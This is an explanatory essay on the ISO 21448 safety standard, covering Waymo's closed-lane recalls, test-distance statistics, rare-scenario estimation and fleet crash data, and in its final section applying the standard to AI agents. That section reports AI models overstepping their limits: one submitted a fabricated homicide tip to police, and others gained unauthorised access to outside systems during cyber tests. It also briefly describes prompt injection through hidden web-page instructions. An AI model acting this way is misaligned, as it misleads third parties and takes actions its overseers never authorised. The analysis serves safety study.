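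Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with the 13 it listed for the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The new incidents show that the problem had not gone away, though the software may still have helped. The fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and nobody can calculate a rate without the number of freeway kilometres driven in each period.

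One likely reason is that "closed lane" covers many different scenarios, such as a ramp with a closure sign, a gap between cones and a police car weaving across the lanes. The June software may have moved some of them from area 2 to area 1 and left others hazardous. A developer who tests the known scenarios still has to argue that the system will behave similarly in the rest, and the autumn incidents are evidence against that argument here.

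According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action. Before it lifts the freeway restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Requiring proof of both abilities makes sense because the spring incidents included failures to detect hazards and failures to respond to them.

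Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though other reports give a total of 15 areas. Waymo continues to test cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. As of 30 November, the new recall had no final remedy, so Waymo was again relying on a restriction. This restriction is much easier to enforce than the ones from the spring, because freeways are marked on a map, while the cars have to detect closed lanes and floods themselves.

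### Circular and missing definitions

The model is easy to apply to a case like the misread road sign, but it is poorly defined. The standard doesn't define "hazardous behaviour", and most of the model's other definitions depend on that term. Defining it as behaviour that results when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency would be circular, because the standard defines both of those as things that contribute to hazardous behaviour. Defining it by its consequences would also be circular, because the standard defines a hazard as something that hazardous behaviour causes.

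Putze and colleagues, who identified this circle, conclude that even the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of the standard, lacks a clear definition. They propose to build the other terms up from harm, and to make several smaller repairs:

| Term | Problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Depends on hazardous behaviour | A potential source of harm |
| Hazardous behaviour | No definition | Behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard |
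| Scenario | Depends on "situation", which has no definition | Return to the research definition that ISO adapted |
| Hazardous event | Two possible readings, one from each standard | An event that combines a hazard with a scenario in which it can lead to harm |
| Exposure | Refers to failures, although nothing has failed | Being in such a scenario, if hazardous behaviour would then make it dangerous |
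| Controllability | Counts only people's reactions | Count the system's own reactions as well |

These changes remove the circularity from the definitions. However, the new definition of hazardous behaviour is very broad. Driving at 110 km/h can lead to a hazard, as can almost anything else a car does, so the acceptance criteria still have to separate tolerable from intolerable behaviour.

Engineers can probably manage with imperfect definitions most of the time, because nobody disputes that braking hard for a road sign is hazardous, but the wording matters more in borderline cases. The San Antonio car slowed down when it detected the water, which a manufacturer could describe as a precaution. Under the repaired definition, driving on into the water is clearly hazardous behaviour, because it can lead to loss of control. Under the published text, an assessor would have to rely on intuition,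 which is a weakness in a standard that vehicle approvals depend on.

Putze and colleagues also note that ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, but what engineers intend, what they write down and what society wants from a car can all differ. Better definitions would not solve this problem. A car that followed a rule to slow down for floods on fast roads would meet its specification, but few people would say this was what they wanted from it.

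### The second edition

On 3 July 2026, ISO began the study of a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448, which is meant to replace the 2022 edition. The committee's experts are still writing the text, and national standards bodies have not yet commented or voted on it.

The new edition could fix the definitions, but ISO has not announced whether it will adopt the repairs that Putze and colleagues proposed. The scope on ISO's project page is the same as in the first edition, covering only road vehicles and excluding mopeds.

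## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has foreseen

Engineers cannot write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, but they can drive a car on ordinary roads long enough that such scenarios ought to turn up, and count how often it behaves dangerously. ISO 21448 includes a worked example of how far the car would have to drive.

### From an acceptance criterion to a test distance

The example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes without cause, which can lead to a crash from behind. ISO uses human drivers as the benchmark: the system may brake without cause no more often than people cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reconstruct the calculation, which starts from traffic statistics:

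B = M / A

Here M is the total distance that vehicles drive in a year, A is the number of rear-end collisions, and B is the average distance between collisions. In a country with 600 billion km of driving and 600,000 rear-end collisions a year (invented figures), B is one million km. Because the statistics are uncertain, ISO suggests taking the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes the limit stricter. Engineers can also add a safety factor.

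This benchmark is strict because most needless braking does not end in a collision. But no braking system prevents every rear-end collision, and one that prevented only a few could cause more collisions than it prevented and still meet the limit.

The acceptance criterion is now a maximum rate, λ, of one needless braking per million km. To turn it into a validation target, ISO assumes that these events follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing none over a distance d is then

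P(0 events) = exp(−λd)

The engineers want a system at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so

exp(−λd) ≤ 0.05, or d ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

A test without a single event therefore supports a rate below λ, with 95% confidence, if the car has driven at least 3/λ. If the engineers decide in advance to tolerate some events, they need a longer test:

| Events allowed | Distance needed | Limit of 1 per million km | Limit of 1 per 100 million miles |
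|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / λ | 3.0 million km | 300 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74 / λ | 4.7 million km | 474 million miles |
| 2 | 6.30 / λ | 6.3 million km | 630 million miles |
| 3 | 7.75 / λ | 7.8 million km | 775 million miles |

A hundred test cars that each cover 300 km a day can drive three million km in 100 days, but they would need 44 years to drive 300 million miles. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for three to ten times the average distance between serious mishaps, and arrives at a billion miles. A RAND paper, whose abstract Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, made the same kind of calculation and also arrived at hundreds of millions of miles.

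The table understates the effect of a single event. If the engineers planned for zero events and see one, the system has failed the test, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that they may not keep driving until they reach 4.74/λ. That would give a bad system a second chance to pass, and a system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the engineers fix the cause of the event, they have a new system, and its test distance starts at zero.

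The test also often rejects good systems. A car with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/λ without an event, and even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time. The 95% is how often the test would reject a system at the limit, not the probability that a system that passes is acceptable.

ISO does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, raising the confidence level from the one in ISO's example to 99% multiplies the required test distance by 4.6. They give ISO's level as 67%, but a factor of 4.6 corresponds to 63%, the level at which the test distance is 1/λ. At 63% confidence, a system exactly at the limit would pass more than a third of the time.

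### Breaking the risk into parts

Engineers can shorten the test by counting something more frequent than harm. ISO's example does this with three conditional probabilities:

R = A / (P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe))

A is the acceptable rate of harm, and R is the resulting limit on how often the hazardous behaviour may occur. Suppose one serious injury per 100 million km is acceptable. When the car brakes without cause, another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a crash in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the crashes cause a serious injury. The car may then brake without cause once per 100,000 km, and the test distance falls from 300 million km to 300,000 km.

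Putze and colleagues find three faults in this formula. It leaves out some of the conditions on which each probability depends, it covers only one hazardous behaviour when several may lead to the same harm, and it treats the probabilities as facts about traffic that hold for any system. They propose an upper bound instead:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The sum runs over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H. Their example of ice on a lorry has two such combinations. With invented figures for each hour of driving, the calculation might look like this:

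| | Ice lying on the lorry ahead | Ice falling off the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering condition occurs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| The car responds badly | 50% (stays too close) | 30% (swerves) |
| The response becomes dangerous | 1 in 10,000 (the ice falls) | 40% (a vehicle is alongside) |
| Someone is hurt | 10% | 20% |
| Injuries per billion hours | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The total is 7.4 injuries per billion hours, which would meet a limit of ten. If the car's route planner starts choosing motorways more often and the car spends twice as long behind lorries, the total doubles to 14.8 and exceeds the limit, even though the car's sensors and its response to ice have not changed. This is why Putze and colleagues want evidence for each probability from the system itself, or at least a reason why a figure from elsewhere is acceptable.

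The decomposition lets engineers measure each factor where it is easiest to measure. On a test track, they can drop a hundred sheets of imitation ice in front of a car in a few days, whereas they might wait decades for that many to fall in front of one on the road. They can count icy lorries by observing traffic.

But the bound holds only if the harm never arises in any other way, because a combination that nobody has identified adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. The method is useful for known hazards, but engineers still need long-distance test driving to estimate the risk from unknown ones.

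### Ten ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing field testing and rated each on four criteria: whether engineers can quantify the reduction, how much the approach threatens the validity of the result, what is still missing before anyone can apply it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective.

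| Approach | How it saves distance | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the acceptance criterion | Counts hazardous behaviour instead of harm | The probabilities may depend on each other |
| Decompose the hazardous behaviour | Measures a frequent precursor, and how often it leads to the behaviour | Data from an older system may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Gives each independent channel an easier target | Channels may share a weakness |
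| Require less certainty | Accepts lower confidence or a smaller safety factor | Hard to justify |
| Test sequentially | Checks the results during the test under a fixed stopping rule | Rarely reduces the minimum distance |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from earlier systems | No agreed way to convert that knowledge into numbers |
| Choose high-yield routes | Drives where trouble is likely, then corrects for the bias | Nobody has worked out the correction for real routes |
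| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how engineers measure nearness |
| Replay old drives | Runs new software on recorded data | New sensors would have recorded something different |
| Test chosen scenarios | Replaces distance with simulation or track tests | No accepted threshold for enough coverage |

They conclude that every approach has missing pieces or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field testing. Continental, a car parts supplier, funded the work. The negative finding is more credible because a supplier would save a great deal of money if one of these methods could replace road tests.

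The two approaches they most want others to develop both study precursors. In extreme value analysis, engineers record how close the braking system came to a needless intervention throughout the test, fit a statistical curve to the closest calls, and extend it to estimate how often the system would brake needlessly. Earlier studies that estimated collisions this way matched accident statistics with far less driving than the zero-event test needs. But the curve can only predict more extreme versions of what the cars have already met, so even thousands of close calls with road signs provide no information about a sheet of ice.

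### The heavy-tail argument

All this assumes that a developer who keeps finding and fixing problems will eventually have a safe car. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that this works if there are extremely many dangerous triggers, each of them rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because the rare cases together make up a large share of the total. A developer might then not be able to afford to find enough of the triggers.

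Koopman's 2018 slides illustrate this with two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each drives a billion miles in testing. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, and the second can meet 100,000. The rows on kinds seen follow from his figures:

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Possible kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
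| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds seen | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | 990 |
| Distance between surprises after every fix | No surprises left, almost certainly | 1.01 million miles |

The second developer has fixed almost a thousand problems and improved the car by 1%. Finding half of the 100,000 kinds of problem would take about 69 billion miles of driving.

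A real car probably has some surprises of each type. If half come from a few common causes and half from the tail, fixing every cause found in the first billion miles doubles the distance between surprises to about two million miles. Doing the same for the next billion miles would add only about 1%, though the developer might expect it to double the distance again.

Even long tests and large simulations can miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that runs ten billion simulated miles based on data from 100 million real ones. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the real data, in which case a simulation built from those data would leave it out too.

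The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the tail is heavy. Koopman's slide has a question mark after the phrase, and his evidence is mostly a long list of odd things that people have seen on roads. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives a better reason, which is that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole is a pedestrian, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole may be a construction worker, and the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of things that can be combined.

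The other assumption is that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Koopman's team found that a vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones. Training on yellow raincoats might well have helped with yellow work vests too. Suppose the second car's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and fixing any one kind fixes its whole group. The billion-mile test would then uncover 63% of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million.

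So how well a fix generalises matters as much as how many rare cases exist. Nobody seems to have measured how well fixes generalise in a commercial driving system. Koopman is pessimistic, and notes that extra training sometimes fails to fix even the problem it targets. Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes again after the company released software it had presented as the remedy, which gives some support to his view.

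### Estimating how much remains unseen

The developer of the second car could have discovered the problem from the test results. Almost every kind of surprise appeared only once, which is a sign that many more are waiting. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this precise. If a sample contains n observations, and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

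probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we remove one observation from the sample at random. The chance that no other observation is of the same kind is exactly f₁/n. The next observation is in much the same position as the one removed, so f₁/n also estimates the chance that it will be of a new kind. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist. It is practically zero for the first car and 990/1,000 for the second, so about 99% of the second car's future surprises should be new.

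Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to situations that a developer has seen, but too rarely to rely on. Their measure is the total probability of all situations with fewer than τ examples:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), over every situation x with fewer than τ examples

With τ = 1, the measure is the probability of situations that are absent from the data. It was applied to two datasets, one from body-worn motion sensors and one from 275 hospital admissions. With finely divided categories and τ = 5, about 95% of the probability in both datasets fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

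They take the agreement as evidence that the problem is general, but it may have more to do with how finely they divided the data. In one of the motion datasets, sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of categories with too few examples rose at each step. If a small dataset is divided finely enough, nearly all of its categories will have too few examples. Their experiments also use the observed share of each situation as its probability, which gives unseen situations a probability of zero. The 95% is therefore not a Good–Turing estimate.

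An estimate of how often a car will meet something new depends on how finely engineers categorise its encounters. Hardly anything will seem new if the category is "pedestrian", but almost everything will if the categories are as narrow as "child in a yellow raincoat, at dusk, beside red lights". The estimate is useful only if the categories follow differences that matter to the car's behaviour, and people are not very good at guessing which differences those are.

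Good–Turing estimation also assumes that the observations are independent draws from the conditions in which the car will operate. Consecutive seconds of one drive are not independent, and a summer of testing in Phoenix is not a sample of a winter in Denver. The estimate also leaves out how dangerous the new situations are. If u is the share of situations that are new, the overall failure rate is

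(1 − u) × (failure rate in familiar situations) + u × (failure rate in new ones)

Good–Turing estimation gives u, the probability that the next scenario is of a type not seen before. Testing known scenarios can't measure the last factor, the probability that such a scenario leads to harm. A car that slows down and gives way when it can't interpret its surroundings could keep that probability low even if u is high.

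### Looking for rare cases before release

Developers do not have to wait for surprises to happen. They can generate scenarios by computer, and Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on how to do so. They sorted the methods into five groups:

- Data-driven methods reconstruct or vary recorded traffic.
- Optimisation searches for the scenarios that are hardest for a particular system.
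- Combinational methods assemble scenarios systematically from small parts.
- Experts write scenarios from their own knowledge.
- Random methods pick the details by chance.

The review derives two requirements from ISO 21448. The scenarios must cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) and foreseeable misuse, and they must help reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. No group of methods met both requirements. Optimisation finds hazards but tends to search only a small part of the scenario space, while combinational methods explore the whole space but don't specifically target hazards. None of the automated methods covered everything a real road might contain, and the missing items included snow, gravel, motorbikes and a broken traffic-light bulb.

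The review covers work from before 2023, and newer generators may have filled some of those gaps. The authors also thought it was possible to cover a limited ODD, and they recommended combining the methods. A simulation program can combine a worker, a loose stop sign and a bend in the road into a scene that nobody had imagined, provided someone has put all three parts into the program. Koopman's objection that simulation tests "only things you have thought of" is therefore slightly overstated.

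Simulation can also estimate how often rare events would cause a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one drive out of 10,000. An engineer can run 10,000 simulated drives, make the car brake violently in half of them, and give each of those drives a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of them end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million drives. Ordinary simulation would need about a million drives to produce one crash.

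The answer is only as accurate as the figure of one in 10,000. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) addresses this by fitting a statistical curve to drivers' behaviour, including the rare extremes. Simulations based on the curve gave crash rates per million miles that were consistent with real statistics. This is good evidence that simulation can handle behaviour that varies by degree, such as braking harder or following more closely. The method does not help with new kinds of events, for which there is no curve to fit.

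### Watching the cars after release

Preparation cannot uncover every scenario, so ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define a monitoring process before release and run it while the cars are in use. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that a car can record the scenario whenever it makes an emergency manoeuvre or enters a minimal risk condition, or when the driver takes over unexpectedly. Only customers' cars can supply large numbers of these records.

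The same team, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, is also developing a way to collect data on ordinary driving. Software would break each drive into simple actions, such as "follow" or "change lane", and describe each with a few numbers instead of the full sensor data. The manufacturer could then estimate how often each scenario happens in real traffic, which the risk decomposition requires. In their paper, the team had not yet settled how to represent the correlations between scenarios.

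Monitoring of this kind depends on a trigger, such as an emergency manoeuvre or a driver taking over. A driverless car that passes between traffic cones into a closed lane without detecting a problem produces neither, so it may record nothing unusual.

Koopman and Wagner's own proposal relies on monitoring cars after release. They accept that a developer cannot be confident of meeting its safety target on the day of release, because only large-scale use can supply the evidence. They would let a developer release a car that it *expects* to be safe enough, after sound engineering and as much testing as is practicable, if it commits to finding and fixing problems quickly afterwards. The developer would have to investigate near misses without waiting for crashes, and could begin with a small pilot.

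A pilot limits the harm done if a car is less safe than its developer believes. If the car's true rate is ten deaths per 100 million miles, rather than one, a pilot of one million miles will cause 0.1 deaths on average, and a full release of 100 million miles will cause ten. But a pilot without deaths is very weak evidence that the car is safe, since even this dangerous car would complete the pilot without a death 90% of the time. Most of the evidence for expanding therefore has to come from near misses, and the developer decides what counts as a near miss.

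Another objection, an ethical one, is that other road users bear the uncertainty without having agreed to it. One possible answer is that delay also harms people if the cars would be safer than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner describe reducing the losses that human drivers cause as a prime motive for quick release, but warn that releasing a car too early could make those losses worse. The answer is therefore reasonable only if the developer actually stops when the evidence turns bad. Koopman and Wagner consider a strong safety culture essential to their approach, and warn against setting low standards at first because later updates will fix the bugs.

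### What a large fleet's record shows

In 2020 no company had enough driverless miles to test any of this. Waymo had 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, regardless of who was at fault. These are its figures for crashes with any injury, per million miles:

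| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

This record is the best available answer to the heavy-tail argument. A crash rate includes the effects of every surprise the cars met, foreseen or not, so nobody has to list the rare cases to measure their total contribution. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is very unlikely to be more than about 15% of the human one. Koopman's second car might never improve, but a car with a heavy tail of surprises can still be much safer than a human driver if few of those surprises end in injury.

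The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Waymo itself lists. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for any injury, using a national estimate that may not suit each city. It does not correct its figures for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It also adjusts the human rates for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says the human baseline varies widely and is hard to determine.

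An independent study also found fewer crashes, though the reduction was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception, although Waymo's own figures for the city are good.

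The evidence is still too limited to support a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles. Waymo's tables combine deaths with serious injuries, and its 271.3 million miles are fewer than the 300 million a fleet would need to support that rate with no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the fleet would need 474 million miles.

Small numbers also limit what the fleet's record can establish about a new place. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Waymo cited Atlanta as evidence that its safety had "remained robust" while its operating area changed. The reduction in injury crashes in general was already statistically significant there. The tables also show 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but zero events in 8.6 million miles support only a rate below 0.35 per million miles. The human rate is 0.22, so the cars could have a higher rate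 of serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta and still have recorded none.

A change to the ODD can put cars in conditions that the existing data don't cover. Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways, so they can't be used to judge freeway driving, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. A fleet can also have an excellent crash record while a serious hazard remains unsolved. None of the closed-lane incidents in Waymo's latest recall caused a collision or an injury, so they did not affect the injury rates.

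Rare events that affect a whole city are also hard to account for, because they break the Poisson assumption that events are independent. The 2025 power cut in San Francisco stopped hundreds of cars in one evening. An earthquake might also stop hundreds of cars and block ambulances across the city. A fleet that has never been through an earthquake has no data from one, however many miles it has driven.

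Koopman argues that every software update potentially invalidates the driving experience before it, and suspects that updates may come weekly. If every update did invalidate the earlier miles, the record would be almost worthless. Waymo was driving over four million miles a week when its total was about 170 million. At that pace, a new version would need three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that it beat the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. It would need about 75 weeks without a fatal crash to support a rate below one death per 100 million miles, and no version is likely to last that long.

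Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, since most updates presumably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, so a developer who wants to count old miles should show that the new version behaves like the old one, for example by replaying recorded drives through both and examining every difference.

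Waymo can then check that claim quickly against its fleet's crash data, at least for common crashes. At four million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would expect about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 21, and its engineers would probably notice. An update that doubled the rate of fatal crashes could go unnoticed for years.

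## Applying the ISO 21448 approach to AI systems outside vehicles

ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but very little in its causal model depends on roads. Software that reads medical images or books flights can also work exactly as built and still do damage. The argument for using the approach on such systems has five premises:

1. The system can cause harm when nothing in it is faulty.
2. People can describe the conditions in which it should work.
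3. They can find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and estimate how often these occur.
4. The system has a safe fallback.
5. Nobody chooses its inputs in order to make it fail.

These premises hold fairly well for a diagnostic imaging model but much less well for a general-purpose language model used as an agent, which decides when and how to use tools such as a web browser.

### The causal model applied to two systems

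| ISO term | Eye-screening model | Web-browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Often fails to recognise unreadable photographs | Has instructions that do not rule out submitting forms |
| Triggering condition | A cataract clouds the photograph | The agent opens a page with a police tip form |
| Hazardous behaviour | Reports that the eye is healthy | Submits an invented tip |
| Possible harm | The patient goes untreated and loses sight | Detectives follow a false lead while a killer stays free |
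| Functional restriction | Exclude patients with known cataracts | Block form submissions |
| Fallback | A specialist examines the patient | Stop the action, end the task and alert a person |

The eye-screening column resembles what happened in Moga, where software gave results for 46 of the 50 eyes that human graders had judged ungradable.

The agent column comes from a real incident, which the AI company Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. On 18 July, in an automated test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

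*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Nobody had told it not to submit forms. This gap is much like ISO's example of an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. The police site marked the tip as spam, which ended the causal chain before anyone investigated the tip.

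Both restrictions in the table have drawbacks. Excluding patients with cataracts would turn away many older people who need screening, and would remove only 21 of Moga's 50 ungradable eyes. Blocking all forms would stop the agent from searching a library catalogue, because a search box is also a form.

### Harm without a fault

This premise is the easiest to accept. ISO lists insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among the causes of hazards that the standard covers, and those insufficiencies are not specific to cars. But some incidents with agents do involve a fault, and whether there is one affects what needs fixing.

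The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident fits ISO 21448 well because the test environment was working as its designers had specified.

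Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A car engineer would treat the misconfiguration as a systematic fault under ISO 26262, and the models' behaviour once connected as a possible insufficiency under ISO 21448. Correcting the connection would fix only the fault, so developers of AI systems outside vehicles also need both kinds of analysis.

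### Can anyone describe the conditions?

An eye-screening model takes one kind of input and is used to answer one question. Its developers can specify the camera, patients and image quality it is meant for, and the FDA made some of these limits part of its approval of IDx-DR, one such model. The list of limits may be incomplete, but a clinic can check whether it meets the ones listed.

An agent's inputs include anything a user types and anything in the pages and files it opens. Software can measure a message's length or identify its language, but neither helps much in predicting whether the message will cause trouble.

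*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, proposes an ODD with five dimensions. Three would be familiar to a car engineer: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. The other two are governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. The paper gives the example of a robot that is able to move through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours under hospital policy.

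Including permission in the ODD differs from practice in the car industry, which keeps the two separate. It is convenient for agents because permissions are often their most important limits. But "outside the ODD" could then mean either that a hospital robot cannot work safely in a corridor or only that the hospital has not allowed it there, and these situations call for different responses.

The paper also treats the five dimensions as separately certifiable, while accepting that they may interact. Separate limits can miss dangerous combinations in agents, as they did in the invented motorway ODD. Anthropic recommends using its web fetch tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Claude API* (2025). It may be acceptable for an agent to read either confidential files or unknown web pages, but an agent that does both could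 open a page with hidden instructions to send the files to a stranger. Christensen and colleagues consider some links between parameters almost impossible to define in advance, though they were referring to physical processes such as weather.

The problem is worse for a general-purpose model. In eye screening, each photograph has one right answer, even if nobody knows it, whereas a general-purpose model's output can't be judged right or wrong until someone specifies its purpose. The text that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police would have been harmless in a crime novel or a file of sample text. The hazard depended on where the text was sent, so no description of the text alone could have separated the safe case from the unsafe one.

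### Finding triggers and counting them

For the imaging model, the calculation that Putze and colleagues proposed for cars works almost unchanged. In Moga, 50 of 686 eyes were ungradable (7.3%), and the software gave a result for 92% of those. Suppose that 10% of these eyes had disease and that the software missed half of it (both figures are invented). Then

0.073 × 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0034

or about three missed cases per thousand eyes, from this one kind of trigger. A clinic could replace the invented figures by sending a few hundred such patients to a specialist.

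Developers of robots can search for triggers in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to a navigation system. Its scenarios are layouts in a structured text format, with features such as clutter, hidden areas and narrow passages, which run in a 3D simulation. A layout counts as a triggering condition if, at any time t before the run ends,

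g(AS(t)) < 0

where AS(t) is the state of the autonomous system and g is its safety margin. For example, g could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed.

The framework labels each failure it finds an area 3 scenario (unknown and hazardous), but once found, the scenario is known and belongs in area 2 (known and hazardous). A triggering condition in ISO 21448 is also only one condition within a scenario, so engineers still have to find which part of the layout caused the failure. These objections are small, and the method is well suited to finding awkward obstacle layouts that people would not have thought to draw.

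Using this approach for a web agent would require a suitable g. A developer can easily write one for money spent or files deleted, but writing one for misleading a stranger is much harder. Another language model could judge the transcripts, but then somebody would have to show when that judge was reliable. Christensen and colleagues exclude learned detectors from their own method for a similar reason, because each would need its own ODD.

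An agent's written reasoning might offer another signal. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a driving model that explains its plans and found that disturbing the camera images changed the explanation in 34% of runs. In those runs the planned path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. The path moved no further when the explanation was completely rewritten than when it changed moderately. A monitor could therefore use whether the explanation changed, but not how much, at least for this model. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their use of ISO 21448 as exploratory, because automotive safety standards do not yet cover such models.

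Counting failures is in one respect easier for AI agents than for cars, because a developer can run many copies at once. To support a rate below one failure per million tasks, the developer needs three million tasks without a failure. With 10,000 copies and 20 minutes per task (invented figures), that takes about four days.

The difficulty is in choosing the right tasks. The two Anthropic reports on cybersecurity tests give very different rates, depending on what one counts:

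| Runs counted | Runs with unintended actions, or incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise, with internet access on | 9 in 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| First scan of cyber evaluations with possible internet access | 3 in about 141,000 transcripts | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search, including many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million |

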